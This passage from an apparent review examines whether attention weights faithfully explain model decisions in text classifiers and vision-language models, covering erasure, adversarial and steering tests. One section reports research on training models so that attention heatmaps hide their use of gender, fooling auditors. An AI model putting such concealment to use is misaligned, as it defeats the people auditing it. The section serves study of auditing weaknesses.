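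A ranking of every word includes many that hardly matter, and their order is mostly noise. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) therefore looked only for the most influential word, the one that lowered the model's confidence most when they replaced it with a blank. They measured how far down the attention ranking that word came. Attention that the model had learned by itself often gave other words the highest weight. Training the weights to match words that people had marked as relevant made them more faithful and improved performance by 4 to 8 points.

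### Why the encoder matters

Attention weights apply to hidden states, but a heatmap displays them on words. With the averaging encoder, each hidden state depends on one word, so the distinction makes little difference. But with a BiLSTM, the hidden states at "waste" and "was" can each contain information from the whole review.

Tutek and Šnajder show how this makes the weights interchangeable. Because the final layer is linear and the weights add up to 1, the network's score before the last squashing function is

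W(Σ αₜhₜ) + b = Σ αₜ(Whₜ + b)

The score is therefore a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would produce on their own. Here are some invented scores for the words "what a waste", where a negative score counts towards a negative review:

| | what | a | waste | Probability of "positive", weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Probability after shuffling to 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
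| Averaging encoder | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Recurrent encoder | −4.1 | −3.9 | −4.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The recurrent encoder has already spread the information used for the prediction across all three positions, so any attention weights give nearly the same average. Tutek and Šnajder found a similar effect in a BiLSTM that classifies news articles. In texts it classified correctly, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89.

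They then penalised the network during training if a hidden state moved too far from the vector for its own word. On IMDB, this lowered the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, only from 88.3 to 87.1. But shuffling the attention weights now lowered F1 by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 without the penalty. This supports the view that mixing between words caused much of the insensitivity. The 13.4-point drop also shows that shuffling hurt the ordinary network's performance, even if the output for a typical review barely changed. Adding layers made the ordinary network even less sensitive, and with three layers shuffling lowered F1 by 1.4 points.

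The same applies to image patches whose representations have already mixed. If the representations of a red car and the road beside it both encode "red car", moving attention from one to the other may change the heatmap a lot while barely affecting the answer.

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) also permutes the entries of an attention head, but to test whether the head puts more weight on a chosen group of words than chance would predict. Unlike Jain and Wallace's permutation test, this does not test whether the pattern of weights affects the output.

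### Removing items until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They tested whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly, not whether those states still correspond to words. Their erasure test sets one weight to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first item leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the weighted average of the hidden states would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

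They first removed a single sentence in recurrent networks that attend to whole sentences. Removing the highest-weighted sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one, and when it did not, the two sentences tended to have similar weights. Across the four datasets, in about 8% to 12% of texts, removing the top sentence changed the decision but removing a random one did not. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision, partly because several sentences in a text can carry the same information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

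To deal with this redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. They compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

Ordering by attention often worked better than random order but worse than ordering by gradient. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In ten of those networks, the gradient order was sooner in more than half of all texts. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often worked slightly better than the gradient alone.

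The results also depended on the encoder. Recurrent networks that attended to individual words often kept their decision until most of the words had been removed. Decisions flipped much sooner when the encoder used only nearby words to represent each word, and sooner still with no encoder. In networks without an encoder, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better.

The gradient has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it estimates how the decision would respond to changes in the attention weights, which are what the test changes. But attention would need to predict the same effects to explain the decision. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance, which fits their results better than saying it is no guide at all. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes such findings as one reason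 researchers moved from looking at attention heads to intervening on them.

Erasure can also mislead, because after many removals the network receives a combination of hidden states unlike any that occurred in training, and its decision may flip for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by defining a faithful explanation as one that predicts the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance, where the interventions are of a kind that the model's training covered. Rescaling the weights prevents one kind of unfamiliar input, but a text with 90% of its positions removed is still unfamiliar to the model.

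### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but rejected the conclusion drawn from the shuffled and adversarial weights. The attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, and training adjusts both together. Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as numbers they could set freely and separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, while the output is a single probability, so a search is almost bound to find other weights that give nearly the same output, whether or not any trained network would produce them.

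Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a second possible explanation does not refute the first. This is convincing if an explanation only has to be a plausible account of the output. But if it has to identify what the output depended on, "waste" and "was" are competing answers, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that it then makes sense for Jain and Wallace to require a unique explanation.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests that take more of the model into account. The uniform-weight test trains the same network with equal attention weights on all hidden states. If this network does as well as the original, the task did not need attention.

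| F1 score | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News topics | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two datasets from their later tests because attention contributed almost nothing there. Its small contribution also weakens the evidence from those datasets against attention as explanation, since an unnecessary component can hardly be expected to explain the result. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) likewise states that a replaceable attention layer is unlikely to explain anything.

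The outcome depends on the architecture as well as the task. Neely and colleagues repeated the test on five tasks and found that uniform weights changed a BiLSTM's accuracy by less than one percentage point on each. But uniform weights lowered a small transformer's accuracy from 77.9% to 59.9% on one set of sentence pairs, where the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other.

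The result also depends on when researchers make the weights uniform. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new network with uniform weights, so it could adapt to them, and lost 2.3 points on IMDb. Tutek and Šnajder made the weights uniform in a network that had already learned to use its own, and lost 10.0 points. As with Perez and colleagues' multipliers, replacing the weights after training measures how much the trained network relies on them, while retraining measures whether the task requires them.

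For the Doom agent, the uniform-weight test has a foregone result, because the instruction reaches the policy only through the gates.

The seed test measures how much attention weights vary without an adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed. The weights stayed surprisingly similar on the short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that an adversarial search could also change the weights for those patients.

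The frozen-weight test gives a simpler model attention weights from another source and keeps them fixed during training and testing. The simpler model encodes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should improve the model's performance.

| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
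| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed best with the original network's weights on three of the four datasets. Those weights beat the ones it learned itself, which gave 0.699 on diabetes. On anaemia, adversarial weights did just as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest this is because one class makes up a large share of that dataset and many summaries contain a handful of telling words. The adversarial weights were also closer to the original ones on that dataset.

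This is good evidence that ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary. But the test shows only that the highlighted words are useful to a different model, not that the original network relied on them.

The adversarial weights in the table came from a fourth test, which trains a whole new network to match the original network's outputs while attending to different words. For each text, it minimises

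TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where TVD is the difference between the two networks' output probabilities, KL measures the difference between their weights, and λ sets how strongly the new network must diverge. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this gives one set of parameters that has to work for every text.

On IMDb, the new network's attention weights were very different, with an average JSD of 0.615, but its score barely dropped, to 0.905. It still scored 0.888 at a JSD of 0.691, which is practically the maximum. Attention was harder to manipulate on Diabetes. The score stayed at 0.775 with a JSD of 0.409 but fell to 0.690, below the score for uniform weights, when the JSD rose to 0.646.

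Together, the two tests give more reason to doubt attention as an explanation than Wiegreffe and Pinter's emphasis suggests. The simple model did worse when guided by the weights of the IMDb network that scored 0.905 than it did with no guidance. A recurrent network can therefore classify reviews well while its attention highlights mostly uninformative words. Ordinary training tends not to produce such a network, but good performance cannot rule it out.

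Tutek and Šnajder add two reservations about the trained adversary. Having to copy the original network's outputs, including its mistakes, may push the adversary towards the same patterns in the text, and so towards similar attention weights. And a large difference in attention weights may mean only that the adversary has found another sensible explanation.

Jain and Wallace established that an attention heatmap from a recurrent classifier does not by itself identify the words that the output depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that learned weights often carry information about which words matter for the task, though this varies by dataset. They accept that other weights can produce similar predictions on some tasks, and say this should worry anyone who wants attention to give the one true account of a model's reasoning.

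Newer work on language models tests more specific predictions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) moves 16% to 24% of the attention from some positions to others, confirms that the weights have shifted, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. A change in the predicted direction is less likely to happen by accident than a change of any kind.

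### Training attention to mislead

An auditor might use attention to check whether a model relies on information that it should ignore, such as a job applicant's gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how a developer could defeat this check. They added a penalty to the training objective,

R = −λ log(1 − Σ αₜmₜ)

where mₜ is 1 for a forbidden word and 0 for any other. The penalty grows as more attention goes to forbidden words. It does not stop the network from using them.

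In one task, a BiLSTM had to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had chosen the data so that gender helped predict the answer. Accuracy was 93.3% without gender words and 96.4% with them. When the words were included, they received about half of the attention. The penalty reduced this share to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

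A three-point gain leaves some doubt about how much the model used gender, but the results of a second task leave very little. The label in this task depended entirely on pronouns, and a BiLSTM without access to them scored 63.3%. With the pronouns and the penalty, it scored 100% while placing less than a millionth of a percent of its attention on them.

Both networks still used the pronouns despite the penalty, but in different ways. A BiLSTM can copy information from a pronoun to its neighbours before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A model without an encoder cannot copy information this way, and its accuracy dropped to about 50% in the same test. Training had instead made its pronoun vectors longer, which offset their low weights.

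The trick did not always preserve accuracy. When the forbidden words made up an entire film review and the only other text was an unrelated sentence, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. BERT, a larger, transformer-based model, stayed at about 91%.

Pruthi and colleagues also showed the heatmaps for the surgeon task to three graduate students. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and 0% when they saw manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights also hid the role of gender but scored only 1.00, because they usually put all the attention on one uninformative word. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show that manipulated heatmaps can mislead people.

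These results show that a low attention weight on a word is poor evidence that a model ignores it. They don't suggest that attention is deceptive in models that weren't trained to hide anything, such as the Doom agent.

### Saliency methods instead of attention

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that most people who use attention as an explanation want to know which inputs mattered, usually in order to understand or improve a model. For that purpose, Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to prefer attention to saliency methods, which are designed to identify those inputs by scoring each input's effect on the output.

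Bastings and Filippova mainly argue that saliency methods cover more of the computation than attention does. An attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information from different words, while a saliency score usually reflects the whole path from input to output. Most saliency methods need only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so attention isn't much easier to obtain. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

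Gradients, gradients multiplied by inputs, and occlusion measure slightly different things. Suppose a model's output is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the inputs are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 4. The gradients are 3 and 0.5, so the output is more sensitive to x₁. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 2, because x₁ contributes nothing to this output. Occlusion sets each input to zero in turn and records the change, which here also gives 0 and 2. In a nonlinear network, the last two methods can disagree.

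Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have limits. Occlusion can produce inputs unlike the training data, some saliency methods are unreliable, and a list of scores for individual words leaves out how the words interact. They also think that studying what attention heads do is worthwhile, and that attention may suit other users and purposes. For object attributes, a method that scores pixels has the same limitation as attention over positions.

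### Counting for or against

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports the output from one that counts against it. For example, if a review calls the service good and the food horrible, and a model classifies it as negative, both "good" and "horrible" may receive high weights, although only "horrible" supports that classification. The Doom agent's gates have the same limitation.

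The correlation test cannot detect this problem because Jain and Wallace used the size of each gradient and ignored its sign. The removal test that Liu and colleagues ran on questions about photographs can detect it, because it checks whether the model's confidence moves in the direction that the top score implies. They also ran the test on text, where they averaged over three ways of removing an input so that the result would depend less on any one kind of unfamiliar text.

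They multiplied attention by its gradient, by the gradient's size alone and by its sign alone to find out what helps. The table gives the share of texts in which the top-scoring word had the opposite effect to the one its score implied.

| Score | Restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% |
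| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% |

The full gradient combines the benefits of its sign and its size. The sign helps for an obvious reason. The size probably helps because it changes which word comes first, favouring words with a substantial effect over those that receive attention but hardly matter.

As Liu and colleagues added layers to the classifiers, almost every method, including the better ones, got the direction wrong more often. A low error rate in a small text model is therefore weak support for using the same method on a large transformer.

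## Tests of attention in vision-language models

Researchers have tested attention in large VLMs in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model says that a car is red, and its attention map is brightest over the car. One test covers the car to see whether the model needs that part of the image. Another checks whether answers are more often correct when the map has a single sharp bright spot. A third forces the attention onto a blue car nearby and checks whether the answer becomes "blue". A positive result in one test doesn't guarantee a positive result in the others.

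### Covering the attended region

One of the clearest results comes from *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026), which added an attention module called a "visual grounder" to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a VLM that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the model writes a premise that needs checking against the image, the grounder attends to the image and returns 32 vectors, which the model takes as input before it continues.

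The researchers tested this model on V*, a set of questions about the attributes and relative positions of objects. It answered 83.8% of the questions correctly with the full images and 77.7% after they masked random regions. When they instead masked an equal number of the regions the grounder attended to most, accuracy fell to 36.5%.

The model clearly depends on what is in the masked regions, but the mask hides them from the whole model, including the VLM, which also receives the image directly. An object detector that only located the right car would pass the same test without contributing to the answer. Training also rewarded the grounder for matching the attention map of another vision-language model, which helped it find the right places. The result is therefore weak evidence about the attention that an ordinary VLM develops.

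*AnswerMap* (2026) reports a similar test of ordinary attention in a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The test divides each image into 64 cells, greys out the eight with the highest values in a map, and repeats questions that the model had answered correctly. The table shows how many answers changed.

| Cells covered | Questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) | Questions about objects and relations (GQA) |
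|---|---|---|
| Highest in AnswerMap's own map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Highest when covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Highest in a gradient-based map | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Highest in attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On GQA, covering the most attended image cells changed fewer answers than covering random ones, probably because the attention maps still contained attention sinks. This is evidence against using raw attention weights to identify the parts of an image the model relies on, but it doesn't rule out that some heads attend to the right place.

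A region can also influence an answer without being necessary for it. *AnswerMap* reports that Song, Wang and colleagues (*Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*, 2026) found that the faithfulness of attention varies by input, and that often no attended region is necessary on its own. Redundancy is one possible reason, as in Serrano and Smith's tests on text. For example, if two road signs show the same speed limit, covering either one leaves the answer unchanged.

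### A map built from answers

AnswerMap is an alternative to attention maps that needs no access to the inside of the model. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows each strip to the model on its own, and asks whether the object in question is there. From the model's scores for "yes" and "no", it computes a probability for each strip:

p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

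The cell in row i and column j is the product of the two probabilities, Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ × pⱼ. An 8-by-8 map takes 16 runs of the model, while covering each cell separately takes 65.

Suppose a red car is in the top-left cell of a two-by-two grid, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the strips that contain it and 0.1 to the others. The car's cell gets 0.81, its neighbours get 0.09 and the opposite corner gets 0.01. If a second red car is in that corner, all four strips get 0.9 and all four cells get 0.81, although two of them are empty. *AnswerMap* acknowledges this limitation.

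Its other test has the model point at the object and checks whether the map has high values there. On one set of descriptions, the map gave the cell the model chose a higher value than a random cell 82% of the time. Attention did so 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, and 63% of the time in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B.

These tests show that the map locates the relevant object. They are weaker evidence that it explains the original answer, because the map comes from 16 new questions about strips, and the model may have answered the original question differently. Qwen3-VL-4B pointed to the right object 94.5% of the time on those descriptions, so any map that located the object would usually match its choice.

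The method is useful for testing attributes because the question can name one. Comparing the maps for "red car" and "blue car" would test whether the model connects each colour word with the right place. The method is less suitable for "the largest car", because a strip that shows only one car leaves out the others needed for comparison.

### Sharp maps and correct answers

People often trust a VLM's answer more when its attention map has one sharp bright spot. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this trust is justified for LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three models from 2023 and 2024. They averaged the attention over heads and answer words and measured how concentrated it was in two ways. One was the entropy of the map, −Σ m log m, where m is the share of attention at each patch, which is low when a few patches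 hold most of the attention. The other was the number of separate bright regions beyond the first.

Neither the number of attention regions nor the entropy of attention predicted whether the answer was correct. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of regions (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy. In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed a single concentrated region, but it incorrectly answered "no".

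Attention contained some information about whether an answer was correct, but not in a form that a viewer could see. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of a model had an AUROC of 0.725, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A probe on a single hidden state scored 0.956. But for PaliGemma on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the probability that the model gave to its own answer predicted correctness better than the probe did (0.892 against 0.795).

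The correlation of 0.001 is easy to overinterpret, because both measures describe the shape of a map and ignore its location. A single bright spot on the wrong object, or on an attention sink, counts as perfectly concentrated. The ideal shape also depends on the question. A good map for counting four apples should have four bright regions, and about a third of the 3,090 questions involved counting. Mixing these with other questions could hide a real relationship. But mixing can't explain the results for questions only about whether an object is present, where the attention measures had an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.505 in each of the three models.

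Attention can matter to a model's performance even if sharper attention doesn't predict success. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. These drops would be more informative alongside the drops from masking random patches, since random masking caused a 6.1-point drop in Zhu and colleagues' model.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations and masking results. Its nine authors include all seven from the earlier paper, and both papers link to the same code and use the same 3,090 questions. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence, not as a finding and a replication.

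Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) finds that LLaVA-1.5 gives nearly identical amounts of attention to objects that are in an image and objects that it mentions although they are absent. *Seeing but Not Believing* examines location, which Mann and colleagues' measures leave out, and reports that models often attend to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly, and that highlighting this evidence improves their accuracy. An attention map can therefore help locate the evidence without indicating whether the answer is right.

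Some spatial maps can help judge reliability. AnswerMap's highest value indicates the model's strongest "yes" for any part of the image. For Qwen3-VL-4B's claims that an object was present, this value separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.833. It may do better than attention because it comes from the model's answers about the object, whereas an attention weight measures only how much a head reads from a location.

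### Forcing attention onto another place

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads in Qwen3-VL-8B whose attention follows the part of the image that the model is describing. They joined six comic panels into a strip and asked about each panel in turn. A head's score is (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ, where Aₖₖ is its attention to panel k when the question is about panel k. They kept the 100 highest-scoring of the model's 1,152 heads.

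They then asked the model what was happening in new strips, without naming a panel, while forcing all 100 heads to attend to one panel they had chosen. The answer described that panel in 83.1% of trials, against 16.7% expected by chance. Forcing 100 random heads did not redirect the answers, and forcing every head in the model produced gibberish.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) concludes that these heads carry out one step of the process, reading from the part of the image the model will describe next. Of the 32 heads it assigns to this step, 23 are in Gandikota and Bau's top 100, but none of its 16 "language heads" are. The steering result shows that the heads can control what the model describes, but not that the model normally depends on them.

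### Twelve ways of choosing the heads

Kadir and Sonntag applied both kinds of test, forcing and blocking, to the same sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Ranking heads by their attention to the region that a question is about leaves three choices open:

- The question can give a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or name an object ("Find the truck.").
- The attention can come from the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the words of the answer.
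- The images can be comic panels or photographs.

Combining these options gives 12 rankings, and the researchers took the top 100 heads from each. The choice of token mattered most. Changing only the token kept about half of the heads in the top 100, whereas switching between comics and photographs kept a median of 84. Two research groups could therefore each claim to have found the heads that connect words to image regions, but share only about half of them.

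The steering test gives the model four photographs in a grid and four possible answers, one for each photograph. It forces the model's attention heads to focus on the photograph that matches the correct answer, then on one of the others. The steering score is the difference in the probability of the correct answer between these two cases. If that probability were 0.7 in one case and 0.3 in the other, the score would be 0.4.

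In the masking test, the model is given a single photograph and asked which of four things it shows. The researchers blocked the heads' attention to the image and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They then subtracted the fall for a photograph that showed none of the four. In one run, masking lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 on matching photographs, a drop of 0.112, and raised it by 0.013 on the others, so the masking score was 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

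They compared each set with at least 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. This matters because some layers may influence the answer more than others, whichever heads one picks. These are the results for heads chosen with photographs:

| Question, and source of the attention | Steering score | Average steering score of random sets | Masking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | 0.159 | 0.092 | −0.002 |
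| Position, question words | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.036 |
| Position, answer words | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| Object, last token | −0.132 | 0.257 | −0.002 |
| Object, question words | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.126 |
| Object, answer words | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.010 |

None of the 12 chosen sets stood out from its own random sets. Some of their steering scores were better than the random averages, but individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84. The single random set in Gandikota and Bau's experiment is therefore a weak comparison, because another draw might have steered the model well. Kadir and Sonntag did not repeat the comic-strip experiment, so the 83.1% remains a measure of how well those heads redirect answers about comics.

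Masking gave much clearer results. Random sets scored close to zero, while the two sets chosen with object questions and question words scored 0.126 (photographs) and 0.116 (comics). Both beat all 250 random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. Several other sets also beat all 20 of their random sets, but 20 comparisons are too few for any result to remain significant after correcting for the 12 sets tested. The experiment shows that the model needs two of the sets, but not whether it needs the other ten.

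A stricter version of the masking test supports this reading. The researchers again used a grid of four photographs and compared hiding the relevant one from the heads with hiding another of the same size. The effect was now large for all eight sets of heads chosen from question words or answer words, at 25% to 53% of the effect of greying out the photograph itself. It was at most 1% for the four sets chosen from the last token.

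Kadir and Sonntag also masked the 100 heads that attend most to images in general, and the score was −0.002. A head can therefore put a lot of weight on the image without the model depending on that head.

### When the heads read the image

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven VLMs to draw a box around an object from a description. Masking 20 selected attention heads, about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The models still wrote boxes in the correct format but put them in the wrong place. Attention from the answer tokens identified the most necessary heads better than attention from the prompt tokens did, which seems to conflict with other work on which tokens to use.

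The tasks probably explain the difference. A model that draws a box has to generate several numbers, and it can attend to the image during each one. In Kadir and Sonntag's masking test, the model only has to choose a letter. When they blocked the image only while the model processed the words of the question and options, the score was 0.140, as high as when they blocked it throughout. Blocking it only at the last token, which produces the letter, gave 0.000, apparently because the model had already extracted the information it needed from the image.

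An attention map from the last token can miss the object even if an earlier token attended to it. For a question about colour, the relevant attention might come from the word "car" rather than from the position where the model writes "red". Park and colleagues found that the heads they had identified using boxes were also necessary for answering questions about attributes. This suggests that both tasks involve finding the object, but it doesn't show which heads copy the attribute itself.

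### How strong a push to give

The steering results also depend on the steering strength, β. Before the softmax, steering adds β to the score of every patch in the chosen region, subtracts β from the score of every other patch, and leaves the scores of the words unchanged. With β = 3, this multiplies the chosen region's weights by about 20 before all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. With β = 10,000, the value in the main experiments, the chosen region gets practically all of the head's attention weight and the text gets almost none.

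Take a head that normally puts 80% of its weight on text, 10% on one car and 10% on another:

| | Text | Chosen car | Other car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| β = 3 | 28% | 71% | 0.2% |
| β = 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In a pilot with β = 3, the two sets of heads that were clearly necessary to the model steered it much better than random sets did, with scores of 0.869 and 0.789 against random averages of −0.103 and 0.204. Each was compared with only five random sets, too few for a firm conclusion. But the pilot suggests that the failure to distinguish chosen heads from random ones may come from the strength of the intervention.

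### How the results fit together

A toy model can produce all of these results at once. Suppose it is asked about the color of a red car with a blue car nearby. It answers "red" if its three heads' outputs sum to a positive number and "blue" if the sum is negative. Heads A and B each put a third of their attention weight on the red car and each contribute +1. Head C normally attends only to text and contributes 0. Any head forced to put all of its weight on the blue car contributes −3.

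| | A | B | C | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | red |
| Hide the image from A | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | red |
| Hide the image from A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a guess |
| Force A onto the blue car | −3 | +1 | 0 | −2 | blue |
| Force C onto the blue car | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | blue |
| Cover the red car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a guess |

The model needs information about the red car, which heads A and B both carry. Hiding the image from A alone doesn't change the answer because B still carries the information, but the model needs at least one of the two heads. Redirecting A's attention does change the answer, so a successful redirection doesn't prove that the model needs the head. Redirecting C's attention also changes the answer, although C normally plays no part in it, so a strong intervention can make an irrelevant head look important.

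The sharpness of the map drops out of this picture because it doesn't determine what the heads read or what else affects the sum. A head may attend to exactly the right car and copy the wrong information, as in the cases where *SPD-Faith Bench* found the right region but the wrong attribute. The text can also outweigh the image. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, split each head's output into the part that comes from image positions and the part that comes from text:

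O = O_image + O_text

The effect of a head's image part or text part is the change in the model's score for its answer when that part is switched off. In some heads, the two parts have opposite effects. For example, a head might put 70% of its attention weight on a green banana, while its image part lowers the score for "yellow" by 0.2 and its text part raises it by 0.9. Overall, the head raises the score for "yellow" by 0.7, even though its attention map is brightest on a green banana.

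The split also shows why a larger share of attention on the image can be misleading. The softmax weights add up to 1, so the image's share rises whenever the text matches the query less well, even if the scores of the image patches stay the same. In the conflicting heads, the text part had outweighed the image part. When Cheng and colleagues weakened only the text part, the models made fewer errors of this kind on five benchmarks.

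## Testing for colour and shape with probes, interventions and changed objects

*SPD-Faith Bench* tests VLMs on 3,000 pairs of images. The researchers recoloured, removed or moved objects in one image of each pair, so they knew the differences. This benchmark is the source of the cases in which attention fell on the right region but the text gave the wrong attribute. The paper concludes that in these cases the model invents an explanation that overrides the visual evidence. The attention map can't establish that, since the model may never have extracted the colour correctly.

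The benchmark also scores noticing a change separately from identifying it. On pairs with two to five differences, GLM-4.5V noticed that the images differed 92.5% of the time but identified only 66.5% of the colour changes. The gap somewhat overstates the problem, because noticing any one of several differences is easier than identifying a particular one. Still, evidence about colour has to come from tests that read colour out of the model or change it.

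### Training a probe for colour

To train a colour probe, researchers run a trained model on images whose colours they know and save a hidden state h from each run. They fit a classifier that predicts the colour from h. A linear probe computes Wh + b, which gives one score per colour, and picks the highest. The researchers train only W and b, then measure the probe's accuracy on new images.

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, trained such probes on Qwen3-VL-8B. Their images were diagrams of five lettered nodes, some joined by arrows, and a typical question was "What color is node A?" With eight colours, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In pilot runs, the probe scored 100% on some patches by outputting whatever colour the patch contained, whether or not the node was A. The researchers added training diagrams without a node A, for which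 the correct answer was "none", so that the probe had to detect the letter as well as the colour.

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn this way. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's hidden states. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

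| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score equally well on the real task, but the second could have memorised nearly everything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this control task. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task gives it the same tag every time, so the best solution is just to memorise each word's tag. This objection matters less for colour, because a red torch is red in every room, but it would matter for "largest", which depends on the other objects.

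Researchers need a control that matches the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have relied only on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, because early positions had a higher success rate than late ones. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the control probes by an average AUROC of 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the model. A colour probe would need a similar control if red objects were usually on the left.

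For the Doom agent, a probe could take the 64 feature values at an object's location and predict its colour. The game has only 18 objects, so if the features distinguish all of them, the probe could learn randomly assigned colours as easily as the real ones. It would be better to train the probe on torches, which come in red, green and blue, and test it on red and blue keycards, because memorising the torches would not help it with the keycards.

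### Usual colour and visible colour

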